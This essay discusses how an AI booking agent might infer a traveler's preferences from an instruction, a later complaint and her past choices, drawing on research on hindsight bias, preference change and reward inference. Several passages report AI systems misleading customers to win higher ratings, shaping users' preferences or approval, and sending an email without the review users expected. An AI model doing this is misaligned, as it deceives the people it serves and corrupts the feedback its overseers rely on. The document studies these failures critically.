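Suppose the airline will still exchange A for B at the original prices. The agent can put the January instruction, the three flights and the March complaint on one screen. It should describe the conflict neutrally, with something like "Your rule picks A, and you said you wanted B." It can then ask about the rule and the booking separately:

- **The rule:** keep it, change it, or leave it for now.
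- **This booking:** keep A, switch to B for $80 more, or leave it for now.

The agent should not preselect an answer, and should vary the order of the answers. Asking two questions lets the user make an exception without giving up the rule.

| Her rule | Her booking | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | Keeps A | She accepts the rule's result here, at this price |
| Keeps it | Switches to B | This case is an exception, and the agent should ask why |
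| Changes it | Switches to B | The rule was badly worded, or she has changed her mind |
| Changes it | Keeps A | She wants something different next time, but not enough to switch now |
| Leaves it | Leaves it | Very little, and certainly not that she approves |

The agent can ask a follow-up question to tell the remaining explanations apart. Drawing on Benjamin and colleagues, it could offer the answers "I made a mistake when I wrote the rule," "I've changed my mind," "This situation is different," "Either flight is fine" and "I don't know." If she says the situation is different, the agent should ask what made it different. The answer might be the second stop, the late hour or the interview the next morning, and each would lead to a different exception to the rule.

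The agent could also show her an earlier booking that she never complained about. If she wants to change that one too, she may object to the whole rule, or she may be agreeing only because the agent is offering changes. Every extra question interrupts her, so the agent should do this only for rules that matter.

It should also record the exact wording, the order of the answers, the prices on the screen and whether she answered or just closed the window. After the Bonn result, nobody should interpret an answer without knowing what the person saw.

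Her answer is one more choice about choices, and each such choice can be questioned in turn without end, but the agent does learn from it what she now wants it to do.

### Where the comparison with the laboratory fails

The laboratory rules were logical axioms, which constrain how choices fit together but don't determine which flight to book. A traveler can satisfy transitivity by always taking the cheapest flight or by always taking the most expensive. So the finding that people return to transitivity is no reason to expect her to return to "the cheapest one."

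People often make exceptions to ordinary instructions without contradicting themselves, as in "the cheapest one, but not that night." But anyone who accepts transitivity as a rule for all her choices and then knowingly breaks it has contradicted herself. We should therefore expect users to keep both the rule and the conflicting choice more often than laboratory participants do, and the agent shouldn't treat this as confusion.

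Participants in the laboratory had broken their own rules, whereas the traveler objected to the result when her agent followed hers. If there was a mistake, the company that runs the agent may also have to pay for it, which gives the company a reason to word the screen so that she keeps the rule.

Most importantly, participants in these experiments had not yet suffered any harm, because they could revise a lottery choice for free before the draw. If the traveler's ticket is nonrefundable, B will cost her another $200, and she may worry that keeping the rule means giving up her claim to a refund. The agent can reduce both pressures by settling who pays for March before it asks about the rule, and by asking what it should do the next time an airline cancels, since she has not yet lost anything in that case.

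## What a later reaction is evidence of

A user who says "I wanted B" may be stating a preference about flights, but people also complain when an agent botches a job, when they have bad luck, or when nobody asked them first. An agent that rewrites the instruction "the cheapest one" after every complaint will often change it when it was fine.

### Five explanations of a complaint

There are at least five things the traveler might be unhappy about, and they call for different repairs.

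| Explanation | A sign of it | What to do about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent executed badly | The booking breaks the rule as she wrote it, because a $105 seat was on sale and the agent missed it | Keep the rule and fix the agent |
| She learned something new | She names a fact that was already true when the agent booked, such as a change of airports between flights, and says it would have changed her answer | Add an exception for that fact |
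| A fair gamble lost | She was content until something went wrong, and has accepted other bookings with the same risk | Keep the rule, unless the odds were worse than the agent thought |
| The agent didn't ask | She would have objected even if it had bought B | Keep the rule about flights and add one about when to check with her |
| Her preference changed | She says the rule was right when she wrote it, and can point to what is different now | Replace the rule from now on, without counting the old booking as an error |

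The agent can check its own logs for bad execution. It has to infer the other explanations partly from what she says, and more than one may be true. For example, she might be angry that the agent didn't ask her, since she would have told it about her interview.

New information and bad luck are easy to confuse, since she usually discovers both after the booking. New information was already settled when the agent booked, while bad luck depends on what happened afterwards. A taxi ride between two airports that was always part of flight A is new information about the option, whereas a thunderstorm that closed the airport is bad luck. Her dislike of a second connection is somewhere in between, because nobody could have looked it up in January, but she will probably still feel the same way on the next trip, so the agent should learn from it.

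### When a good bet loses

Suppose A's second connection is so tight that one traveler in ten misses it, and that missing it would cost her $300 in hotel bills and lost work. She would also pay $30 to avoid the stops themselves. Compared with B, A saves her $80 on the fare and costs her 30 + 0.1 × 300 = $60 on average, so she gains $20 on average by taking it. She comes out $50 ahead nine times out of ten, but when she misses the connection she is $250 behind and tells the agent that it should have booked B.

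If she doesn't mind risks of this size, the agent should still book A the next time it faces the same odds. Her complaint may be sincere, and B would have been better that night, but nobody could have known that when the agent booked.

She may find this hard to accept, because people misremember how likely things seemed once they know what happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which they knew little about, and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Reading that an outcome had happened made it seem more likely even when the report was false. Most people didn't notice the effect, and they overestimated what they would have known without the ending.

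This is hindsight bias, and a modest amount of it is enough to make our good bet look bad. If the traveler now remembers the risk of missing her connection as 25%, A seems to have had an expected cost of 30 + 0.25 × 300 = $105, which is more than the $80 it saved.

Showing her the original odds would help, but probably not completely. In five studies, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described decisions and their results to undergraduates. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result could not reveal anything the decision maker should have known. In one case, a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. This outcome bias affects how good a decision seems even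 when everyone agrees about the odds.

The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, who each judged 15 medical decisions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people online and found the bias again. The original participants judged successes and failures side by side, which might have helped them be consistent, while the replication showed good and bad outcomes to different people. Like the replication's participants, an auditor sees only one outcome for a case.

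In some of the studies, Baron and Hershey also asked people how willing they would be to let the decision maker decide for them. People were more willing after a good outcome. So if the traveler stops letting her agent book flights after a missed connection, she may be responding to luck.

Still, an outcome can be evidence about the odds, especially when the agent has little other evidence. With our numbers, A stops being worthwhile once the chance of a missed connection passes about 17%. If the 10% estimate came from 20 misses in 200 trips, one more miss makes it 21 in 201, which is still about 10%. If it came from 1 miss in 10 trips, the record is now 2 in 11, or 18%, and the agent has some reason to switch to B. To tell these cases apart later, the agent needs to record its estimate and the basis for it when it books.

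### When hindsight is better informed

An early reaction isn't necessarily more trustworthy than a late one. Someone who rates a service immediately has to guess how things will turn out, and the service may have influenced that guess.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem in chatbots that give advice to shoppers and other customers. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In simplified notation, a customer who rates the advice immediately is reporting

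Σ b(s) U(s)

Here s stands for a way the world might be, U(s) is how well she does if it is that way, and b(s) is how likely she thinks it is. A chatbot can raise this total by making her more optimistic, which changes b, without finding her a better television. Liang and colleagues therefore replace b with a prediction that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her:

Σ P(s) U(s)

The method simulates what the customer would do after the conversation and the outcome, then shows the result to an evaluator before they rate the chatbot. In the experiments, another language model did the rating during training.

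In simulations, training chatbots on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied while their purchases got worse. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models were 8K, when neither was.

The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had to decide whether to buy a product to meet a particular requirement, and could learn its hidden features only by asking the chatbot. Participants rated the service once after deciding and again after the buyers found out whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

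| Feedback in training | Rating before the facts | Rating after the facts | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| In hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Before the facts came out, people gave the chatbots nearly the same ratings out of 5. Anyone who relied on those first ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good, though one was misleading its customers.

This is a strong case for waiting, but only where hindsight reveals facts about the option. Whether the television had 8K resolution didn't depend on the buyer's luck, so the study doesn't show that people judge gambles better once they know the outcome. The formula also averages over all possible outcomes, whereas the traveler in the hotel lobby is reacting to only one. An agent could get closer to the average by showing her the likely results of ten such bookings, nine that went smoothly and one that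 didn't, and asking whether she wants to keep the rule.

### When she objects to not being asked

A person can dislike what an agent did even when it produced what she wanted. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this "delegation regret". They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students had used chatbots but had little experience with agents. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

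| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to anyone. All 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Eight students had a similar but milder reaction to the scheduling task, where they were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

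Choosing the wrong file to submit could have hurt a student's grade, yet few wanted the agent to ask before checking the files. The agent only named a file, which they could look at before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that people want to be asked when an action is irreversible and other people will see it, rather than whenever the stakes are high. They acknowledge that the email differed from the file check in other ways. If irreversibility does matter, being asked would matter more to the traveler if A was nonrefundable.

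The task was to draft *and send* an email, so the students had told the agent to take the action they later regretted. They still expected a last look at the email. One student thought the agent should have stopped for a review "Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written". Similarly, the traveler may have meant "rebook the cheapest one" as permission to choose a flight and expected to see it before the agent paid.

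The evidence that people regretted a *good* result is also weaker than it first appears. Students rated the email the least successful of the five tasks, so they may have been unhappy partly with what it said. None of the scales measured regret; the researchers inferred it from students' written comments and their wish to give approval first. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. The study covered only one agent, in a version that never showed drafts first. A better test would have the agent send the same email to the same professor but show a preview to only half the students.

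The study doesn't show how much people value making a decision themselves, as opposed to catching errors before it is too late. Past choices can't settle this, as in the birthday present example. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people how they felt.

In an online experiment, 2,365 people divided money between themselves and a partner in some rounds, and a computer divided it in others. One choice was between $2 each and $4 for the participant alone. People rated each outcome for guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction. The researchers used participants' own choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feeling, then applied those weights to the computer's decisions.

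By this measure, people were better off when the computer decided. The gain was worth $1.03 on average for the less equal splits, where people got the money without the guilt of taking it. For the more equal splits, it was worth $0.37, but this fell to $0.17 when people knew what else the computer could have chosen, and a gain that small could be due to chance.

People could also sometimes decline to divide the money and take a fixed sum instead. They were worse off choosing the sum than if the computer had given it to them. Declining to choose is itself a choice that people have feelings about. So our traveler's choice to delegate her flights doesn't show how she feels when the agent makes a decision she wasn't expecting it to make.

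These results come from small sums and a situation designed to cause guilt, which may be nothing like picking a flight. In separate surveys about more serious matters, the researchers found the opposite. People expected to feel better about measures such as higher penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early if the measures were voluntary rather than mandatory. An agent therefore can't assume either that she wants to decide or that she would rather not.

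The agent can still ask her a question such as, "If I had shown you all three flights and you had picked A, how would you feel about it now?" If she says she would be content, her complaint is mostly about not being asked. If she says she would still wish she were on B, being asked would not have been enough. She is guessing how she would feel in a situation that never happened, so the agent should give her answer more weight if it fits how she has reacted to other bookings.

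### When the agent has changed what she wants

If the traveler hurts her back in February, she can sensibly prefer nonstop flights in March without having been wrong in January. The agent should follow the new preference. The problem is harder when the agent helped change her preference.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is worried about her health and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries did this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

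Most methods of training AI systems assume that preferences stay fixed, and earlier attempts to drop that assumption were limited. Carroll and colleagues describe a person by a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is her state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ is how she would score an action in that state. The AI system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. If no policy is best according to every θ she could come to have, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which θ to use.

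One approach is to score each action by the user's state of mind at the time, adding up R_θₜ over each time t. In the researchers' example of how this can go wrong, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one scores −100 but makes him a believer, so each later one scores +100. Over more than two rounds, the system gets a higher total score by converting him than by leaving him alone.

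Scoring everything by Bob's initial state of mind, R_θ₀, protects him in this case. But if he starts out as a believer, the same scoring implies that the system should keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. Always following the traveler's January instruction would have the same defect, because it would hold her to a view she might have good reason to abandon.

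The paper compares eight ways of scoring, and each either encourages influence that people might well object to or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many settings. The researchers also point out that the same numbers can describe influence we would welcome. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which Bob hates at first and then loves, the system that changes his mind looks like a good teacher. His preferences before and after don't show whether the influence was legitimate, so we also need to know how they changed.

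The traveler's approval can lose its value as evidence in the same way. Approval is evidence that a booking suited her only if she would have been less likely to approve of one that didn't. If she normally approves of 90% of the bookings that suit her and 30% of those that don't, her approval triples the odds that a booking suited her. If the agent then spends two months showing her glowing reviews of whatever it is about to book, until she approves of 90% of both kinds, her approval no longer changes the odds.

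Her approval still shows what she is pleased with now, which the agent may need to know for the next booking. (Whether it can also ratify a booking she never authorized is a separate question.) But it can't show that the agent chose well, because the agent would have got the same approval for a bad booking. If we treated it as evidence anyway, we would give the agent a reason to influence her opinions instead of improving her travel plans.

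Not all influence has this effect. If the agent truthfully tells her that A involves changing airports, she may change her mind, but her approval will still depend on what the flights are like. Selective truth is harder to judge, because an agent can mention every drawback of A and none of B without saying anything false. An auditor would do better to look for evidence the agent didn't shape, such as flights she booked for herself on another site.

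There is some evidence from real use that approval can be misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. (Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.) They had a language model flag conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, take over their moral judgments or make personal decisions for them. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even where the transcript showed that they had come to believe something false. This shows that users often fail to object, but it doesn't prove that they prefer to be misled, because people chose which conversations to rate and we don't know how they would have rated a more careful answer.

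### Regret and fault

Sharma and colleagues instructed the language model to count a user as having acted against her own judgment because of Claude only if she had taken a specific action under its influence and then either regretted it or recognized that it didn't reflect her own judgment or values. Some users, for example, sent romantic messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The instructions include the rule "Regret alone is insufficient." They exclude users who regretted something they had done before the conversation, users who followed technical advice that turned out to be wrong, and users who weighed Claude's advice, made up their own minds and had a bad result. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about 0.018% met the test.

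The rule is meant to identify Claude's influence on what people do, and it needs adapting for an agent that acts by itself. The agent did book A, but the traveler's regret doesn't establish that it should have done something differently. To show that, someone has to connect the regret to a particular act or omission, such as a change of airports the agent failed to mention or a question it had time to ask. The traveler makes that connection by saying "I'd have told you about the interview if you'd asked," but not by saying "I wish I'd never gone on that trip." Even in the first case, an auditor would still need to check whether the agent had any reason to ask.

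A user's lack of regret doesn't show that the agent did what the user wanted. In about 50 conversations where users had adopted false beliefs, and many had acted on them, most users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Other users may regret what they did but never come back to say so.

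## Estimating preferences with a model of human error

The agent may have a rule from January, a complaint from March and a few old bookings. The unambiguous choice relation, P*, leaves flights A and B unranked unless the agent has a reason to discard some of this evidence. The main alternative is to keep all the evidence, make an assumption about how people make mistakes, and look for the preference that best explains everything the traveler did.

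### Assuming a way of choosing

Manzini and Mariotti (2014) argue for this approach, which they call model-based, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*. Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) summarize their argument in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject. If people choose by rough procedures, the analyst should say what the procedure is. For example, a diner might first settle on Mexican food and then pick the best Mexican restaurant. The traveler might likewise settle on "something tonight" and compare only the evening flights. Such a procedure rules out some combinations of choices, so her record could prove it wrong. Manzini and Mariotti would also use survey answers or physiological measurements to decide between procedures.

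They admit that two procedures may fit the same choices, and that even a single procedure can be interpreted in more than one way. If the traveler never considers nonstops, she may be overlooking them or may think them too extravagant to look at. Economists are adopting the approach anyway. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes researchers who model both people's welfare and "the forces that guide them towards unwise decisions".

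Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has one true ranking and that some mental process distorts it. For each possible true ranking, the analyst lists the rankings the person might display, then keeps only the true rankings that could have produced every ranking the person did display. One process they consider is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough.

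Suppose our traveler satisfices, meaning she takes the first flight that is good enough, and the app lists flights by price, in the order A, C, B. In March she went past A to reach B, so A wasn't good enough that night and B was. The model therefore ranks B above A. Her choice of A in January doesn't contradict this ranking, because A came first on the list and may have been good enough.

Now suppose the app lists the flights in the order B, A, C. In January she went past B to choose A, and in March she took B, the first flight on the list. By the same reasoning, A ranks above B.

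An error model can reverse a ranking on which all of a person's choices agree. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. She puts b above a both times, so P* does too. But suppose that anyone who swaps two distant options also swaps everything between them. One of her reports has c and d in the wrong order, so it must also have a and b in the wrong order. Only two true rankings could have produced both reports, and both put a above b.

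### Flights she never saw

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that a person chooses her favorite among the options she notices. That assumption alone fits any choice, since she may have noticed only the option she took. They therefore also assume that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. Someone who reads only the first page of search results meets this condition if that page doesn't change when something on the second page sells out.

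Under this condition, some choices reveal what she prefers. Suppose she takes x when y is available, but switches to something else when y is removed. Removing y must have changed what she notices, so she must have noticed y before. She still took x, so she prefers x to y.

Their main example is set in a supermarket, but it works just as well in a booking app. The first screen has room for two flights, and the traveler never scrolls. She would rank the four flights D, E, F, G if she saw them all. The app always puts F and G on the first screen if they have seats. E and G belong to the same airline, so the app won't show both on that screen. D appears only if there is still room.

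| Flights with seats | On the first screen | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| D, E, F, G | F, G | F |
| D, E, F | E, F | E |
| D, E | D, E | D |
| E, G | G | G |

When G has seats, E never appears on the first screen, so she never takes E. P* therefore ranks G above E, although she prefers E.

An observer can correct this from her choices alone. When G sells out, she switches from F to E, so she had noticed G and preferred F. When F sells out as well, she switches from E to D, so she had noticed F and preferred E. She therefore ranks E above F and F above G.

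Bernheim handled such cases by dropping the affected choices, which requires knowing about the first screen. Here the observer only had to assume that her attention met the condition.

The method can also rank fewer options than P*. The person in the earlier example took a over b, b over c and c over a, and took a from all three. P* ranks a above b and b above c. Under limited attention, we can infer only the first ranking, because he might like c best and have overlooked it on two of the menus. If his choices had been consistent, we could usually infer even less under limited attention, because we learn from reversals. Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2015), in *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention*, suggest filling such gaps with a ranking like P* wherever it doesn't contradict the attention model.

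It is hard to tell from choices alone whether inattention explains them. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, show that many other models of choice are equivalent to special cases of limited attention. A record of which options the traveler viewed would help more than a longer record of bookings. *Limited Consideration Sets and Financial Decision-Making*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a Chinese financial platform's log of every asset page that more than 13,000 investors viewed. A booking agent could similarly check whether the traveler ever opened the page for B.

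### Combining the rule and the complaint

Computer scientists usually put probabilities on what a person might want and update them with Bayes' rule:

P(preference | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | preference) × P(preference)

Suppose that, as far as the agent can tell, the traveler is equally likely to care most about price or time. The agent also has guesses about how each kind of traveler behaves.

| What matters most | Prior | Writes "cheapest" | Complains about A | Product |
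|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Time | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.180 |

The probability that price matters most is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.180), or about 0.56. The rule alone would have raised it from 0.50 to 0.69, but the complaint offsets most of that increase.

Now suppose price-minded people complain only 10% of the time. The first product falls to 0.045, and the probability that the traveler cares more about price falls to 0.20. Her behavior is the same, but the agent has gone from leaning towards price to being fairly confident that she cares more about time. The two explanations are equally likely if price-minded people complain 40% of the time.

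The answer depends on how often price-minded people complain for some other reason, such as bad luck, hindsight bias or annoyance that nobody asked them. If they often do, a complaint is weak evidence of which flights a person prefers. The calculation also assumes that, among people with the same priorities, those who write the rule are as likely to complain as those who don't. This may be false, because a person who writes blunt rules may also write blunt complaints.

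### The noisy-choice formula

For choices, researchers often get these probabilities from the Boltzmann formula:

P(c | u) = exp(β u(c)) / Σ exp(β u(c′))

Here u(c) is how much she likes option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ she could have taken. β measures how reliably she picks what she likes, and is unrelated to the β for present bias. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the option she likes most. When β is above 0, she is less likely to make a large mistake than a small one.

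*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula from satisficing. If we know only that a person falls short of the best possible result by a certain amount on average, the formula describes her choices with the fewest added assumptions. The larger this average shortfall, the lower β is.

Suppose avoiding A's two stops is worth either $50 or $130 to the traveler, with equal probability, and she picks B herself even though it costs $80 more. With β = 0.02 per dollar, she would do this 35% of the time if the value is $50 and 73% of the time if it is $130. The agent should now assign a 67% probability to $130. With β = 0.1, it should assign 95% after the same choice.

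An agent that sets β too high will therefore mistake a careless tap for a considered judgment. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from data helps. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate β without some choices where the person's values are already known. If we double β and halve every u, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities. Fares can help set the scale, provided a dollar matters equally to her every time.

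### An instruction as evidence

The same reasoning applies to what people write down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is picturing lawns and dirt paths when she programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her objective doesn't mention, and drives into it.

They propose that the robot should treat the objective as evidence of what Alice wants, given the situations she had in mind. An engineer is likely to write an objective to the extent that it produces good results in those situations:

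P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × expected result)

The "expected result" is how well the robot would do in the situations Alice pictured, judged by her true objective. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities for the true objective. The situations she pictured had no lava, so objectives with and without a penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior in them. Her silence about lava is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind it.

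The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out what the robot would do under every objective Alice might have written. One shortcut is to run her objective in the original situations and treat the resulting behavior as a demonstration by Alice. β then acts as the number of demonstrations, so the robot learns more from an engineer it considers skilled.

In simulations on a grid, the literal robot drove straight through the lava. A robot that used this method and also planned cautiously went around it. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for some squares. The literal robot relied on the sensor named in its objective, while the cautious one headed for a target where the two readings matched.

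Our traveler is in Alice's position. Suppose that in January she pictured only cancellations where the cheapest flight has one short stop. "The cheapest one" would have worked equally well whether avoiding two stops is worth $50 or $130 to her, so her instruction leaves the two values equally likely. But if she pictured nights like the one in March, and was choosing between "cheapest" and "nonstop", then with β = 0.02 the same instruction implies a 71% probability that the value is $50.

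### Language models and unstated aims

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatics, the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means by considering what else she could have said. For example, "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". The comparison has become more useful now that people give agents instructions in ordinary language. Recent work on language models develops several parts of the idea.

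*Language and Experience* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that learns partly from other players' advice. The agent uses a language model to estimate how likely a speaker is to give that advice if she believes a particular theory of the game. Our agent could get the 0.9 and 0.4 similarly, using a language model to estimate how likely each kind of traveler is to write "rebook the cheapest one". However, these numbers would describe travelers in general, and this traveler may be unusual.

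Language models are now fairly good at this kind of interpretation. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested them on a game in which a listener interprets a speaker's clue, and found that the strongest models were about as accurate as people. *PragReST* (2026) cites several studies in which models struggled to infer what speakers leave unsaid, but those studies date from 2023 to 2025.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) is closest to the example of the robot and the lava. It gives a language model a robot's stated goals and plan, and asks what other goals the human probably had in mind. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) considers how the user's intent may change during the conversation while the agent sees only her messages. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) develops the cautious side of the idea by giving less weight to rewards that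 both the system and human raters are unsure about, without trying to recover the true objective.

### Why behavior cannot separate aims from errors

All these methods start with an assumption about human error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent cannot learn both a person's preferences and their errors from behavior alone, however much data it has.

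They call whatever turns a person's aims into actions her planner, and it includes all her biases and bad habits. If R stands for her aims, p for her planner and π for what she would do in every possible situation, then

p(R) = π

Even if an observer knows the user's policy π completely, too many combinations of planner p and aims R would explain it. We can pick any aims and pair them with a planner that produces π regardless of the aims. That pair fits her behavior perfectly, so her behavior doesn't rule out any aims.

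The natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

1. A short program can work out π from any explanation that fits, by applying its planner to its aims. So no explanation can be much shorter than π itself.
2. A short program can also turn π into an absurd explanation. For example, she wants nothing and acts purely from habit, or she wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment.
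3. These absurd explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be, and a sensible one can't beat them by more than a small margin.
4. We can also take the sensible explanation and reverse both parts, so that she wants the opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, her behavior stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

So favoring simpler explanations can't distinguish what the traveler wants from its exact opposite. If she always picks nonstop flights for herself, she may like them and be good at choosing what she likes, or she may hate them and be very bad at avoiding them.

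The argument depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which steps like reversing a sign are short. They also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't prove that the sensible explanation is longer, but the argument about opposites doesn't depend on that claim.

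Kőszegi and Rabin made a similar point about choices with their example of cake and death, and they thought common sense would resolve the problem. Common sense does rule out the absurd explanations. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. But common sense is less help with our traveler, because she may care most about price and complain a lot, or care most about time and have written a careless rule, and both explanations are ordinary.

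### What could fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing "normative assumptions", and hope that a few modest ones will be enough. Satisficing and the Boltzmann formula are both candidates. It seems best to start with the assumptions we are surest of, as Kőszegi and Rabin did when they assumed that people value money equally whichever way a coin lands.

Once some assumption is made, data from several settings can help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate objective for each environment, then treats all of them as evidence about one true objective. The traveler could say what she would want on a quiet Tuesday, before an interview, and when the price gap is $200. Other settings can also test the agent's guesses. If she complained about half of the earlier bookings that were both the cheapest and nonstop, complaining is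 probably a habit, and this complaint is weak evidence about whether she minds stops. This inference still assumes she complains for the same reasons each time.

Fitting preferences and errors together can improve predictions, but better predictions don't show that the inferred preferences are right. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on language models with preferences that the researchers intended them to have. The joint model predicted new choices better than a model that fitted only the preferences, and better than one that fitted the errors but held the preferences fixed at the intended ones. The language models may have had preferences other than the intended ones, or the fitted preferences may have absorbed some of the errors. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, we can't determine which from the accuracy of the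 predictions.

The agent can also ask the user. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, proposes that analysts rely only on choices people say they would want themselves to repeat. In a survey that Ferreira cites, 929 people considered choices such as a job with more sleep against one with more pay. In 28% of cases, the option they thought they would choose differed from the one they would want themselves to choose, which a record of choices would not show. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about putting what a statistical model has inferred into plain language that people can edit. The agent might write, "You'd pay up to about $100 to avoid a second stop," and let the traveler correct the figure.

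Assuming that the user usually means what she says is much safer than guessing how often price-minded people complain. It is still an assumption, because answering a question is also behavior, and someone might always say the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### The cost of a wrong model

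*Human irrationality* (2021) measured the effect of assuming the wrong kind of human error. The researchers simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and inferred their aims, first with the correct model for each person and then with the Boltzmann formula for everyone. Using the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and headed for a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further away. An observer using the Boltzmann formula would conclude that the distant reward couldn't be much better. An agent would make the same mistake if it inferred that the traveler doesn't care for nonstops when she had looked only at the first screen.

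*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more encouraging. In simulations, and with demonstrations by real people, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors about what people wanted. The two findings are compatible, because mistaking a short-sighted person for a far-sighted one is a large error. An agent can probably still infer what its user wanted if it is slightly wrong about how often she makes mistakes, but probably not if it is wrong about whether she saw the flight.

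Testing the model on tasks where the person's aim is already known can reveal a large error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that we can't use the Boltzmann formula to infer people's aims from their behavior if it can't explain their behavior when we know their aims. The paper's alternative, which allows for systematic mistakes, predicted people's behavior better.

Acting on an estimate of a user's preferences makes the estimate's errors worse. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that a system trained to score well on an estimated preference model will favor whatever the model overvalues. Suppose an agent estimates how much a user would like each of forty flights, and its estimates are right on average but each is slightly off. The flight with the highest estimate is more likely than most to be overrated.

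### When impulses look like preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a case in which the usual error model fails in a predictable direction. They describe a media platform that wants to make users better off but sees only how much they use it. Users act partly on impulse, so their behavior can differ from what they want. In the model, users can have long sessions that do them very little good, and changes to the platform can raise usage steadily until users suddenly quit altogether.

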